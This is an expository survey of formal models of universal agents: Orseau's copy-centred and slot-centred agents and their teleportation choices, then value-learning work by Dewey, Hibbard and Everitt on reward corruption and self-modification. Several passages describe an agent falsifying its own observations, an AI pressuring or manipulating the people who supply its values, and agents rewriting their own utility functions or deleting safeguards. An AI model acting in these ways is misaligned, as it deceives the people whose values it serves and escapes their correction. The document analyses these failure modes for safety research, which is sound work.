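Orseau adds the restriction that where the environment copies an agent, and what each copy observes, may depend only on that agent's history, its latest action and the numbers of the slots involved. He calls such environments history-based. Agents in them cannot affect each other, so after a duplication the two copies are effectively in parallel universes. These universes still have something in common, because one program generates them all. The more they differ, the longer that program has to be, and the less weight it has in a universal mixture.

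The restriction is there because the universal mixture contains no world with a second AIXI. Hutter called this the grain of truth problem in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), and thought a satisfactory solution would deserve a Nobel prize or a Turing award. Choosing a smaller class of environments does not obviously help, because an agent that is optimal for a class usually seems to fall outside it, so two such agents still could not model each other. Orseau avoids the problem by not letting the agents interact. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* later proposed a framework in which universal agents can interact.

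The restriction makes the model much less realistic. Copies cannot talk, trade, share work or get in each other's way. The model cannot even describe a shortage of space. If a building has ten computers, the room left for another copy depends on how many copies the other agents have already made, and a history-based environment cannot use that information. Real copies of an AI on one network would affect each other all the time, and sharing work is an obvious reason to make a copy. The model can still represent a single agent's decision about whether to let the environment copy or delete it, which was the decision Orseau wanted to study.

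### Which slot am I in?

Once the environment can copy an agent, AIMU's definition no longer determines which future observations are the agent's own. Orseau lists several possible rules, some deliberately odd. The agent could count the observations in slot 1 as its own, or those in the slot it occupies now, or those at step t in the slot whose number is the t-th prime. It could count the first of its copies, all of them, or only the ones with the lowest reward. It could count every agent with the same history, whether or not they are related, or every agent that has ever output the actions 11011. Each rule leads to a different optimal agent. Orseau develops three of these agents but leaves open whether they behave correctly, since it is unclear what correct behaviour would be.

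Two of the three have to estimate which slot they are in, because later observations can depend on it. Let μ(i has h) be the probability, in environment μ, that the agent in slot i has history h. An agent with history h then gives slot i the probability

Pᵢ(h) = μ(i has h) / Σⱼ μ(j has h)

Suppose the environment copies an agent from slot 1 to slots 1 and 2 and sends both copies the observation 0. Both have the same history, and each of the two probabilities is 1, so each copy gives slot 1 a probability of 1/2. If the copies had received different observations, each copy's history would fit only one slot, so each would know its slot. If the environment made the second copy only half the time, and every agent still observed 0, the two probabilities would be 1 and 1/2, so an agent would give slot 1 a probability of 2/3.

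### Counting every copy

The copy-centered agent counts the rewards of all its copies. Write μ(i→j, o | h a) for the probability that the environment copies an agent with history h and latest action a from slot i to slot j and sends that copy the observation o. The value of action a is

V(h, a) = Σᵢ Pᵢ(h) · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(h a) · Σₒ μ(i→j, o | h a) · [ r(o) + γ V(h a o) ]

where r(o) is the reward in observation o and V(h a o) is the value of the action that the policy chooses next. The agent averages over the slots it might be in, then over the slots that might receive a copy, then over what that copy might observe. The weight of a copy is

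wᵢⱼ(h a) = μ(i→j | h a) / Σₖ μ(i→k | h a)

In a deterministic environment, this is 1 divided by the number of copies.

The sum could be infinite if each copy had a weight of 1, though that might seem fairer. Suppose the environment duplicates every agent on every step, each agent always gets a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. The number of agents doubles while the discount shrinks by a tenth, so each step contributes 1.8 times as much as the one before. The total would also be infinite if the reward were only 0.1, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the larger reward. A smaller γ would not solve this, because another environment could make more copies per step. With equal weights that sum to 1, the total is 10 for a reward of 1 and 1 for a reward of 0.1.

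Orseau admits that equal weighting is an arbitrary choice. In his conference talk on the model, he gave two interpretations of the weighting. The agent may care equally about all its copies, or it may expect to become one of them without knowing which. The formula is the same either way, so we cannot tell from the agent's behaviour which interpretation is right.

The weights are equal only among the copies made from one agent on one step. Strangely, this means the value of a copy depends on whether it can tell itself apart from the others, even when the pattern of copying is the same. Suppose the environment duplicates an agent into slots 1 and 2, and on the next step leaves the first copy alone and turns the second into three, making four agents. If the first two copies saw different things, a later reward in slot 1 counts for 1/2 in the original agent's plans. If all the agents have seen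 the same things throughout, the later agents cannot tell which of the four slots they are in, and the same reward counts for only 1/4.

The formula also seems to need a correction for random environments. Suppose the environment flips a coin to move the agent to slot 2 or slot 3, and the agent gets a reward of 1 in either slot. There is always one agent, and it is certain to get the reward. But each slot has a probability of 1/2, and the definition of w also gives it a weight of 1/2, so the reward contributes only 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Dividing by the number of copies in each outcome, then averaging over the outcomes, would give the correct value of 1. The problem does not arise in deterministic environments.

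In 2014, Leuenberger proposed a weighting based on the similarity of mental states rather than ancestry. An agent in mental state a gives the utility of any other mental state b a weight of 2^−K(b | a), up to constant factors, where K(b | a) is the length of the shortest program that produces b from a. An exact duplicate requires almost no program, so it has nearly full weight, and each extra bit of program length halves the weight. Under this rule, copies matter less to each other as their experiences diverge, and a stranger with a very similar mind matters somewhat. In Orseau's formula, a copy's share doesn't shrink as its experience diverges from the others', and a stranger has no weight.

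### Counting one slot

The static slot-centered agent counts only what happens in one fixed slot. Orseau compares the slot to a bank account whose balance the agent wants to increase while ignoring all other accounts. For slot i, the value is

Vᵢ(h, a) = Σₒ μ(i→i, o | h a, always in i) · [ r(o) + γ Vᵢ(h a o) ]

The condition "always in i" means that the agent has never left the slot. If the environment moves it to another slot and back, the rewards after its return don't count. Without this condition, the agent would have to consider what other agents might do in the slot while it was away, and the model excludes such interactions.

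Every copy inherits the same favourite slot, even if it lives elsewhere. A copy that can tell from its history that it is elsewhere gives every action a value of 0, because nothing it does can affect its favourite slot.

The dynamic slot-centered agent instead counts the slot it occupies at the moment of choice. It has to work out its location from its history, and its successor may know less about this than it does, so the formula needs more than the simple change that would be enough if the agent always knew its slot number.

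### Plans that the successor will not follow

An agent is time-consistent if, when a situation arises, it takes the action it had predicted it would take. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give an example of inconsistency in *Time Consistent Discounting*. An agent can collect a single reward whenever it likes, and the reward grows from 1/2 on step 1 to 2/3 on step 2, 3/4 on step 3 and so on. If the agent cares equally about the present step and the next one and ignores everything later, it decides on step 1 to wait and collect 2/3 on step 2. On step 2 it also considers step 3, so it waits again, and it never collects anything. With a geometric discount of 0.9 per step, the agent would collect 3/4 on step 3, because waiting for 4/5 would then be worth only 0.72.

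Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent's discounting is time-consistent exactly when its later weights are proportional to its original ones. If the weights depend only on the delay, they must be geometric for consistency. The m-step window that Orseau and Ring gave their reward-seeking agent in 2011 is therefore not time-consistent. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) treats time inconsistency as bad planning by an agent that wrongly anticipates its own actions. The paper avoids the problem by using a fixed lifetime and recursive value functions.

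Orseau's multi-slot agents use geometric discounting, so their discount causes no trouble. Their difficulty is that an agent may know its slot when its successor will not. The dynamic agent therefore needs two formulas:

V(h, a) = Σᵢ Pᵢ(h) · Vᵢ(h, a)

Vᵢ(h, a) = Σₒ μ(i→i, o | h a) · [ r(o) + γ Vᵢ(h a o, a*) ]

The first averages over the slots the agent might occupy now, and the second gives the value of an action for one particular slot. The successor will take action a*, the action with the highest V after the history h a o. It chooses a* using its own estimate of where it is, but the present agent evaluates the result only for slot i.

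For example, suppose an agent in slot 1 knows that the environment will duplicate it into slots 1 and 2 whatever it does. It can have the copies labelled, in which case each copy observes its slot number but gets no reward on that step. If it declines the labels, both copies get a reward of 0.2 and observe the same thing. On the next step, each copy goes left or right for the last reward it will ever receive:

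| Action | Reward in slot 1 | Reward in slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Discounting makes little difference over two steps and can be ignored. Without labels, a dynamic agent's successors each assign probability 1/2 to being in slot 1. Going left is then worth 0.5 and going right 0.6, so both go right. Slot 1 gets 0.4, for a total of 0.6 with the earlier 0.2. With labels, the copy in slot 1 goes left and gets 1, so the dynamic agent asks for labels. An agent that ignored time consistency would assume that its successor also knew it was in slot 1 and would go left. Expecting 1.2 without labels, it would decline them and get only 0.6.

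The three value functions give these results:

| Agent | Value without labels | Value with labels | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-centered | 0.8 | 0.9 | Labels |
| Static, for slot 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | No labels |
| Dynamic | 0.6 | 1.0 | Labels |

The copy-centered agent prefers to have labels because they let each copy choose the better action for its own slot, for an average of 0.9. The static agent doesn't need labels, because without them both copies act as if they were in slot 1 and go left, which gives slot 1 its full reward and slot 2 nothing on that step.

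The same requirement explains why V(h a o) in the copy-centered formula has no slot number. The copy will have only the history h a o, so the agent has to evaluate the future from that history alone, without using the slot numbers it has just averaged over.

Orseau calls the optimal agents for known environments AIMUcpy, AIMUsta and AIMUdyn. Replacing the known environment with a mixture of all computable history-based environments gives the learning versions AIXIcpy, AIXIsta and AIXIdyn. In a companion paper, Orseau tested whether they would agree to teleportation.

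### An environment that runs all the others

One very short program in this mixture simulates every ordinary environment at once. It starts with one agent in slot 1. On step t, it copies the agent in each occupied slot i to slot i and to slot 2^(t−1) + i. The copy in slot i observes 0, and the other observes 1. After three steps there are eight agents:

| Slot | Observations | Slot | Observations |
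|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0 | 7 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 0 | 8 | 1, 1, 1 |

Orseau calls this the universal multi-slot environment because of a theorem about deterministic, single-agent environments whose observations are always 0 or 1. For any such environment q, after every step, exactly one agent in the universal environment has a history that q could have produced.

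The proof is by induction. At the start there is one agent with an empty history, which is consistent with q. Suppose that after some number of steps only the agent in slot i has a history consistent with q. When it sends its next action, q would respond with either 0 or 1. The universal environment makes two copies of the agent, one of which observes 0 and the other 1, so exactly one copy observes what q would have returned. The descendants of all the other agents have histories that already contradict q, so there is again exactly one agent whose history is consistent with q.

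Suppose q sends the agent's latest action back as the observation. If the agent sends 1, then 0, then 1, the matching observations are 1, 0, 1, and the matching agent is in slot 6. The theorem depends on the environment copying the agent before sending observations within each step. Otherwise, both copies would receive the same observation, and no slot would hold the other history.

For every sequence of 100 bits, the universal environment is certain to contain an agent that observes it. An environment that chooses its observations by flipping a coin can also produce any such sequence, but each has a probability of only 2^−100. After enough steps in the universal environment, some agent's whole history looks like a series of chess games. On the next step, one of its two copies will see the game continue as expected, and the other will see something else.

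When the agent updates its weights, the coin-flipping environment loses half its weight at every step. The universal environment loses none, because some agent was certain to observe whatever this agent has observed. If the universal environment's program is 100 bits shorter than the true environment's, it remains about 2^100 times as heavy forever.

The extra weight does no harm, because one copy observes 0 and the other observes 1 whatever the agent does. The universal environment therefore adds the same amount to the value of every action, and the other environments in the mixture determine which action is best. Orseau notes that a variant that swaps the two observations depending on the action would have some predictive power. In that variant, a slot-centered agent could control what its own slot receives, but the swap makes no difference to a copy-centered agent, which averages over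 both copies.

Orseau thinks the constant weight raises questions about what anyone can know about the world. Hutter had considered similar theories in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) and proposed a way to penalize them. His simplest example is the sequence formed by joining the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. It contains every finite string, including a complete description of our universe, but finding that description in the sequence takes as much information as writing it out. Hutter therefore judges a theory by its own length plus the length of a program that locates the observer within it. For an ordinary large universe, that program is short. He estimates that picking out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed takes about 75 bits, the Earth 3 more, and one person among 7 billion another 33.

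Hutter's rule would remove the universal environment's advantage. After t steps, that environment has 2^t occupied slots, so specifying the agent's slot takes about t bits. Each observation therefore adds about one bit, which halves the environment's weight, just as each observation halves the weight of the coin-flipping environment. The universal environment's weight stays constant only if we test whether some agent in an environment has this history, without counting the bits needed to specify which agent.

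## 2014: which agents accept teleportation

In the philosopher Derek Parfit's version of the teleportation puzzle, a scanner destroys the traveller's body on Earth, and a machine on Mars builds an exact replica out of new matter. Parfit reports two common reactions in *The unimportance of identity*. Some people think that the traveller wakes up on Mars, so the machine is just the fastest way to travel. Others think that the traveller dies and a mere replica wakes up. The two sides disagree about whether the person on Mars is the traveller, not about whether the two are exactly alike.

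Software can already teleport, since a program can move from one computer to another. In *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, the companion to his paper on the multi-slot model, Orseau asks whether an AIXI-like agent would agree to such a move in return for a reward.

He describes two extreme views of an agent's identity. A "contentist" identifies itself with its information (its software and memory), wherever that is. A "locationist" identifies itself with the hardware it runs on. Mixtures are possible. The copy-centered agent, which counts the rewards of all its copies, represents the contentist. The slot-centered agents represent the locationist. The static one counts only the rewards of a fixed slot, here slot 1, and the dynamic one counts those of the slot it occupies when it makes its choice.

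### Cut and paste

In the cut-and-paste environment, the agent chooses at each step between staying in its slot for a reward of R′ and moving to the next slot for a reward of R. Only one agent exists at any time, and it observes only its reward. Suppose, for example, that R′ is 0.5, R is 0.6, and the discount γ is 0.9.

Orseau's Proposition 1 is that AIMUcpy, the copy-centered agent that knows its environment, moves when R is greater than R′ and stays when R is smaller. A move leaves exactly one copy, with a weight of 1, which then faces the same choice and rewards as an agent that stayed. The values of the two actions therefore differ only by R − R′. In the example, always moving is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 and always staying is worth 5.

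By Proposition 2, the dynamic agent AIMUdyn always stays if R′ is above 0. However large the reward for moving, moving has a value of 0 for this agent because the reward arrives in a slot it does not count. The static agent for slot 1 stays for the same reason.

Ordinary AIXI has no concept of a slot, but it can still act in this environment because it builds its history in the same way as the other agents. To AIXI, the history looks like a record of choices between two buttons, one giving reward R and the other R′. By Proposition 3, for any ε > 0, there is a history after which AIXI presses the button with the larger reward, as long as the rewards differ by more than ε.

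The proof divides the environments that are consistent with the history into two groups. Those in the first group, with total weight A, will behave like the two buttons forever. Those in the second, with total weight B, could still turn out to be different. In the first group, moving gains R − R′. In the second, anything might happen, but no future is worth more than 1/(1 − γ). Moving is therefore better if

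R − R′ > (B/A) · 1/(1 − γ)

If B is a thousandth of A and γ is 0.9, R only has to exceed R′ by more than 0.01. A longer history that tests more of the alternatives makes B smaller. But the proof assumes that someone chose the actions in this history well. It does not show that AIXI, which can stop exploring too early, would run these tests if it chose all its own actions.

### Copying first and deleting later

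A computer that moves a file to another disk usually copies the file first and deletes the original afterward. Orseau's other environment treats the agent in this way. An agent that stays gets R′, as before. If it accepts the offer, the environment copies it both to its own slot and to the next one. The copy in the next slot gets R, while the copy in the old slot gets 0. One step later, the environment deletes the copy in the old slot, whatever that copy does. An agent that accepts twice and then stays produces this sequence:

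| Step | Choice | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept | Reward 0 | Reward R | Empty |
| 2 | Accept | Deleted | Reward 0 | Reward R |
| 3 | Stay | Empty | Deleted | Reward R′ |

Parfit had described a human version called the Branch-Line Case. The scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth. He can talk to his replica on Mars, but he learns that he will die of a heart attack within days.

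The locationist agents again refuse teleportation. AIMUdyn refuses when R′ is above 0 (Proposition 5), and so does the static agent for slot 1. If either agent accepted, its slot would yield a reward of 0 and no reward after that.

The copy-centered agent may accept, but it asks for much more than in cut and paste. Let V be the value of accepting every time. Each of the two copies has a weight of 1/2. The copy in the old slot gets 0 and has no future, while the copy in the new slot gets R and then faces the same choice again. Therefore

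V = ½ · 0 + ½ · (R + γV), which gives V = R / (2 − γ)

Staying forever is worth R′/(1 − γ). Past choices don't affect later rewards, so the best policy is either to accept every time or never to accept. According to Proposition 4, AIMUcpy accepts exactly when R/(2 − γ) is greater than R′/(1 − γ), that is, when

R > R′ · (2 − γ) / (1 − γ)

R must be more than 11 times R′ with γ = 0.9, and more than 101 times R′ with γ = 0.99. (The printed proof attaches the weights of 1/2 to the wrong action, but its result is correct.) In the example with rewards of 0.5 and 0.6, always accepting is worth 0.55, compared with 5 for staying. The agent would accept only for a reward of more than 5.5 per trip, which is impossible if rewards can't exceed 1.

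The fraction (2 − γ)/(1 − γ) equals 1 + 1/(1 − γ), which helps to explain the reward the agent requires to teleport. Multiplied by R′, the first term is the reward the agent gives up on this step, and the second is the value of staying forever, R′/(1 − γ), which the doomed copy loses. A more patient agent places a higher value on staying, so it requires a larger reward to teleport. The value of always accepting, V, hardly grows with patience, because the weight of the surviving line halves on every trip. After 10 trips, the survivor's reward counts for 1/1,024 of its full value in the original agent's plans. Orseau notes that V therefore never exceeds R, however little the agent discounts the future.

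### How much depends on equal weights

Orseau tries no weights other than his arbitrary equal ones, but his derivation is easy to repeat with a weight of w on the surviving copy and 1 − w on the doomed one. The value of always accepting becomes V = w · (R + γV), and the agent accepts when

R > R′ · (1 − γw) / (w(1 − γ))

The table gives the smallest acceptable R as a multiple of R′. Only the first row comes from Orseau's paper; the other rows are new calculations from the formula above.

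| Weight on the surviving copy | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 101 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 12.1 |
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At γ = 0.9, changing the weight from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the reward the agent requires to teleport from 11R′ to about 2.1R′. Nothing in the environment favours either weight, so the figure of 11 reflects Orseau's weighting rule much more than teleportation.

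Under this formula, the agent behaves exactly as if each trip succeeded with probability w and killed it with probability 1 − w. With equal weights, it acts as though it had an even chance of dying, although one copy is certain to survive.

Most of the reward the agent requires to accept teleportation compensates for the future lost by the copy that will be deleted. If this copy lived for 10 steps at the usual reward R′, instead of getting a single reward of 0, the agent would still require about 4.5R′, given equal weights and γ = 0.9. The required reward would fall to R′ only if the environment deleted the original before it could become a separate agent, as in cut and paste.

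### Why AIXI never expects to be deleted

By Proposition 6, AIXI accepts delayed deletion on the same terms as cut and paste. After a suitable history, it accepts whenever R exceeds R′ by more than ε. In the example, AIXI assigns a value of about 6 to always accepting, whereas AIMUcpy assigns 0.55 to the same policy in the same environment.

The proof relies on the fact that an agent that can still accept or refuse has never been the copy in the old slot. Each time one of its ancestors accepted, the agent descended from the other copy, so its memory contains a reward of R after every acceptance. Cut and paste could have produced exactly the same history, so the proof of Proposition 3 applies again.

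If AIXI accepts 20 times in a row, the environment gives 20 agents a reward of 0 and deletes them, and one agent survives with a memory of 20 successful trips. The deleted agents received 0 when AIXI had predicted R, but each had only one step left, and no later agent inherited its memory. Orseau calls this "a kind of anthropic effect", meaning that the evidence is biased because only survivors are there to observe it.

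More experience makes the bias worse. One hypothesis in AIXI's mixture is that a fair coin decides each trip, giving the agent either R or a reward of 0 followed by the end of all observations. The copy-centered agent in effect treats the offer this way. But each success that AIXI remembers halves the weight of this hypothesis relative to the one that teleportation is safe. Even if the coin hypothesis started out 1,000 times as likely as the safe one, it would be about 1/1,000 as likely after 20 successful trips.

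Whether AIXI is making a mistake depends on what we count as the agent. If the agent is always the copy that arrives, its prediction of R is right every time. If it becomes both copies, its prediction is wrong for one of them on every trip. AIXI's observations cannot settle this, because they would be the same in both cases.

Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, describes a similar problem with human testimony. A company scans a dying patient's brain, destroying it in the process, and then runs a simulation of him. If someone asks the simulated person whether he has just woken up from his deathbed, he will say yes. He would say the same if the patient had died and a clone with false memories had taken his place. Collecting answers from many such simulations would not show which had happened.

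### Agents that know the rules of copying

The learning versions of the multi-slot agents get no more information than AIXI. Orseau therefore expects all of them to behave much like AIXI when they consider every computable environment. A survivor cannot learn from its observations that another copy ever existed, and its history fits an environment without copies just as well.

To study agents that understand the offer, Orseau restricts the environments they consider. These environments all copy and delete agents as in the delayed-delete experiment, with the same R and R′, and differ only in which slots they use. Any computable rule may determine which slot an agent occupies next if it stays, and which slots its two copies occupy if it accepts. The agent thus knows what will happen to its copies but not which slots they will occupy.

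AIXIcpy, the learning copy-centered agent, then makes the same choices as AIMUcpy (Proposition 7). The copy-centered value depends on what the copies receive and not on their slot numbers, so each policy has the same value in every environment of the class, and the agent has nothing left to learn. At γ = 0.9, AIXIcpy accepts only for more than 11R′. If Orseau's expectation about the unrestricted class is right, the same agent would accept for barely more than R′ when no one had told it about the copying. Its value function would be the same, but it can count only copies that it has some reason to expect.

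The static agent AIXIsta behaves quite differently from AIMUsta. Suppose that R and R′ are equal and positive, and that AIXIsta is forced from the first step to follow a fixed computable policy, such as "always accept" or "never accept". By Proposition 8, if this lasts long enough, AIXIsta will keep following the policy forever once it is free to choose.

Because the static agent counts only rewards it gets while it has always been in slot 1, environments in which it has already left that slot add nothing to the value of any action and cannot affect its choice. The remaining environments fall into two groups:

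- In some, the forced policy will keep the agent in slot 1 forever. Their total weight is W.
- In the others, the policy has kept the agent in slot 1 so far but will eventually move it elsewhere. Their total weight shrinks as the training continues, and at some point it falls below any chosen ε.

Continuing with the policy is therefore worth at least W · R/(1 − γ). One environment in the first group keeps the agent in slot 1 as long as it follows the policy, but moves it to slot 2 as soon as it departs from it. Let v be the weight of this environment. Departing is worth nothing there, so the total value of departing is less than (W − v + ε) · R/(1 − γ). Once ε is below v, continuing is better.

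For example, let R = 1, γ = 0.9, W = 0.5, v = 0.01 and ε = 0.005. Continuing is worth at least 5, and any departure is worth less than 4.95. The difference is small, so the assumption of equal rewards matters. The proof does not show that the habit would persist if the other action gave a noticeably higher reward. Training also takes longer for a complicated policy, because an environment that enforces one needs a long program. This makes v tiny, and training has to continue until ε is even smaller.

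Orseau attributes the agent's behaviour to "mere habit" and "fear" of the unknown, since any change might take it out of the slot that defines its identity. But the agent may have left that slot long ago. If it accepts 100 times in Orseau's original environment, the survivor is in slot 101. It still plans as if it had always been in slot 1, because its actions have value only in that case. An observer who saw it accept every offer would probably take it for a contentist, although its value function is purely locationist.

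### What the value function assumes

Orseau defines an agent's identity by how it plans its future, so the choices of the agents that know their environment follow almost directly from their value functions. AIMUdyn refuses to move because its designer made it count only its present slot. Neither its refusal nor the copy-centered agent's acceptance is evidence about whether a teleported agent would survive. The less predictable results for AIXI and AIXIsta show that an agent's choice also depends on what it can observe, and that two agents with different ideas of identity can behave the same way.

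It is also doubtful whether the copy-centered agent is a true contentist, because its rule follows ancestry more closely than content. Before the copying, the agent cares equally about both copies. Afterward, the copy in the old slot counts only its own descendants, and it will have none. The copy in the next slot has the same program and memory except for one observation, yet the doomed copy assigns no value to its future. An agent that identified itself with its information would presumably still care about this near-duplicate.

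Parfit (1987) takes the opposite view of the Branch-Line Case. The replica will look after the traveller's children and finish the book he had planned. On Parfit's view of persons, the traveller on Earth should regard his prospects as about as good as ordinary survival. An agent with this attitude would not ask for 11 times its usual reward to accept teleportation.

Leuenberger, who worked independently of Orseau, comes closer to Parfit because his formula weights a future mind by its similarity to the present one. He proposes comparing a case where a person teleports between today and the day after tomorrow with one where the person stays at home. The test divides the average weight that today's mind gives to the later mind in the first case by the average weight in the second. If the ratio is close to 1, teleportation is an acceptable way to travel, and if it is close to 0, teleportation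 amounts to suicide. He suggests the same test for destructive brain scans and for programs that travel over the internet.

If the program that turns today's mind into the later one is 10 bits longer for the teleported traveller than for the one who stayed at home, the ratio is about 1/1,000. But changing the programming language could easily shift these lengths by 10 bits. Leuenberger acknowledges that the constants are unknown and that no one has an efficient way to approximate the formula. So no one can yet use his test to decide an actual case.

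No later work seems to extend or dispute the eight propositions directly. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists both of Orseau's 2014 papers in its references. A few other works deal with related problems. In *Toward Formalizing Teleportation of Pedagogical Artificial Agents* (2018), Angel, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider artificial teachers that move from one body or device to another. They want an overseeing system to verify that students will probably believe they are still dealing with the same teacher. Identity therefore depends on what observers believe, whereas Orseau's agents have to decide for themselves. Angel and colleagues also write that all earlier treatments had been informal, although Orseau had published his proofs four years before.

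*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) discusses copies that arise by mistake, for instance when a network transfer fails to delete the agent at the source. This resembles Orseau's delayed deletion, except that the source agent is never deleted. If the copies calculate identical rewards from shared information, reward belongs to the type of agent rather than to any single copy. Orseau's copies do not meet this condition, because one gets R and the other gets 0.

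Müller challenges the seemingly natural assumption that someone who expects to wake up as one of N copies should give each a probability of 1/N. If a machine makes infinitely many copies, each slightly less like the original than the one before, or makes them at different times, Müller finds no obvious way to assign the probabilities and argues that physics does not supply one. Orseau's model avoids the infinite case because it allows only a finite number of agents at once.

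In Müller's theory, an agent at any moment is an abstract pattern, and algorithmic probability determines which pattern it should expect to become next. If the pattern exists in several places, the agent is the pattern they all share, whereas Orseau's slot estimates assume that the agent is in one of those places and doesn't know which. Müller concludes that shutting down a computer simulation does not generally end the existence of those inside it. If he is right, Orseau's formulas incorrectly assign a deleted agent no future. But according to Müller, only the person who goes through such an event could check the prediction.

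## 2011 to 2021: which value functions keep an agent from changing its own goals

The copy-centered and slot-centered agents differ in whose future they count. A value function must also specify which utility function is used to evaluate that future. AIXI has only one utility function to use, because nothing can change it. If an agent can edit its own code, its value function could use either the utility function the agent has when it makes a choice or the one it will have afterward.

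The delusion box, a 2011 thought experiment in which an agent falsifies its own observations, led researchers to look for utility functions that false observations could not satisfy. They then asked whether an agent with such a function would keep it.

### A pool of possible goals

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* appeared in the same 2011 proceedings as Orseau and Ring's papers. Dewey argued that a reward-seeking agent will alter its environment to get reward, whether or not this achieves what its designers wanted. He proposed giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions instead. According to the definition that LessWrong's *value learning* page quotes, each function U in the pool has a probability P(U | h) that depends on the interaction history, and the agent calculates an expected value over the whole pool. The utility in the value formula becomes

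u(h) = Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

For example, suppose a robot has to serve a guest the right drink and gives tea a probability of 0.6 and coffee 0.4. If it serves tea without asking, its expected utility is 0.6. If it asks and gets an honest answer, the probability of one drink rises to 1, and so does the expected utility of serving it. The robot therefore has a reason to find out what the guest wants, although nobody rewards it for asking.

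Dewey's agent is only as safe as the rule its designers write for P. Suppose the robot makes poor coffee, which satisfies the coffee goal only to a degree of 0.5. Asking honestly is then worth 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.8. If the robot can also pressure the guest into saying "tea", and P takes every answer at face value, then pressure is worth 1 and the robot will use it. But if P is a sound estimate of what the guest wanted all along, a forced answer is no evidence, so the probability of tea stays at 0.6 and pressure is worth only 0.6. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) studies the general problem, in which an agent's present values give it a reason to resist or steer the learning of new ones, and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

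### Utility computed from a model of the world

Hibbard kept a single utility function but had it score the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, the agent first looks for the program q that best explains its history, which is the one that maximizes P(h | q) · 2^−|q|, where |q| is the program's length in bits. This program has internal states that the agent does not observe directly. If z is a possible sequence of these states, the utility of a history is

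u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the world contains a bit that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its previous action matches the current bit. It can observe the bit or switch on a delusion box, which lets it choose what it sees. An agent that watches the bit matches it on three of every four steps and half the time on the other, so its utility averages 0.875. With the box on, the agent can't see the bit and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

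The agent also has to learn that the world is separate from what the box shows, which it can do by switching the box on for a step or two and then off again. Its observation then returns to the earlier value, so something other than the observation must have stored that value.

This remedy works because the agent needs new information. An agent with an accurate model of a deterministic world could predict everything without looking, and Hibbard notes that it would then place no extra value on continued observation. The designers also have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. If the goal is John Smith's health, they can supply a description and some photographs of him, but the agent may find nothing in its model that matches them. Hibbard expects designers to manage this for the physical world. He offers the two examples rather than a general proof.

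Even with a perfect model, another kind of corruption is possible. If utility depends on how satisfied people are, the agent can raise it by changing the people, and it can use the model to work out how.

### People who supply the values

Hutter warned in 2005 that an AI whose reward comes from humans might manipulate or threaten them. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (2015) proposes a safeguard within a framework that also changes how the agent calculates value.

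The usual value formula looks forward through every possible future. An agent with limited computing power can't use it to judge an upgrade, because it cannot work out now what it would compute with a faster machine. Hibbard's agent looks back instead. At step t, it calculates how much each earlier step i turned out to be worth:

v(i) = [ u(hᵢ) + γ u(hᵢ₊₁) + … + γ^(t−i) u(h_t) ] / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

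Here hᵢ is the history up to step i. The divisor makes values over short and long stretches comparable. With γ = 0.9, a constant utility of 0.5 gives a value of 5 over any number of steps. The agent adds these values to its history as if they were observations and learns a model that predicts them. It then takes the action with the highest predicted value. If its values have risen after past upgrades, the model can predict that they will rise after another one. Hibbard compares this to chess programs, whose ratings rise with search depth regularly enough to estimate an improved program's strength before it is built.

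To calculate utility, the agent simulates people and asks how much they would value a given history. The difficulty is choosing the date from which to take these people. If the agent always consults people as they are at the time, it can follow humanity's changing values, but it also gains by making people easier to please. If it consults people as they were on one fixed date, it gains nothing by changing them. But the agent's definition has to move that date forward now and then, and an agent that plans as if the date were fixed may delete the part of its definition that moves it.

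Hibbard's solution is to consult people as they were just before each action and then check for manipulation. The agent compares how people at a later step value the events after the action with how people just before the action value those same events. Under the strictest version, the action is worth 0 if the later valuation is ever higher. For example, if people before the action value the outcome at 5 and people afterward value it at 6, the action gets 0. One weaker version uses the average difference between the valuations, and another uses the trend in that difference.

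The rule acts only on past actions, so it prevents future manipulation only if the agent's model generalizes correctly. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that it will, and suggests estimating the probability instead. The comparison also does not show what caused the change. People may come to value something more because they have learned the truth about it, or for reasons unrelated to the agent, and the action still gets 0.

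### Two ways for an agent to rewrite itself

A carefully designed utility function is of little use if the agent later replaces it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) presents two models of how this could happen.

In the policy-modification model, each action is a pair (a, π′), where a is an ordinary action in the world and π′ names the policy that will choose the next pair. The name could be the text of a program, for example. There are always more policies than names, because policies can respond to past choices of policy. An agent that always names its current policy never modifies itself. This model is close to Orseau and Ring's first model of 2011.

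The utility-modification model replaces π′ with u′, the agent's next utility function. The next policy is then whatever is optimal for u′, so changing the goal also changes the behaviour. Conversely, any policy is optimal for a utility function that gives 1 when the latest action is the one the policy would have taken and 0 otherwise. The two models therefore allow the same changes in behaviour, and differ only if the agent also uses its new utility function to judge the change.

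Both models let the agent make any modification at any time. This exaggerates what a real machine could do, but a guarantee that holds for such an agent also holds for a less capable one. Everitt and colleagues also assume "modification independence", meaning that utilities and observation probabilities depend on what the agent does in the world and not on how it rewrites itself. This excludes the Simpleton Gambit, where the environment reads the agent's code.

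### Three value functions

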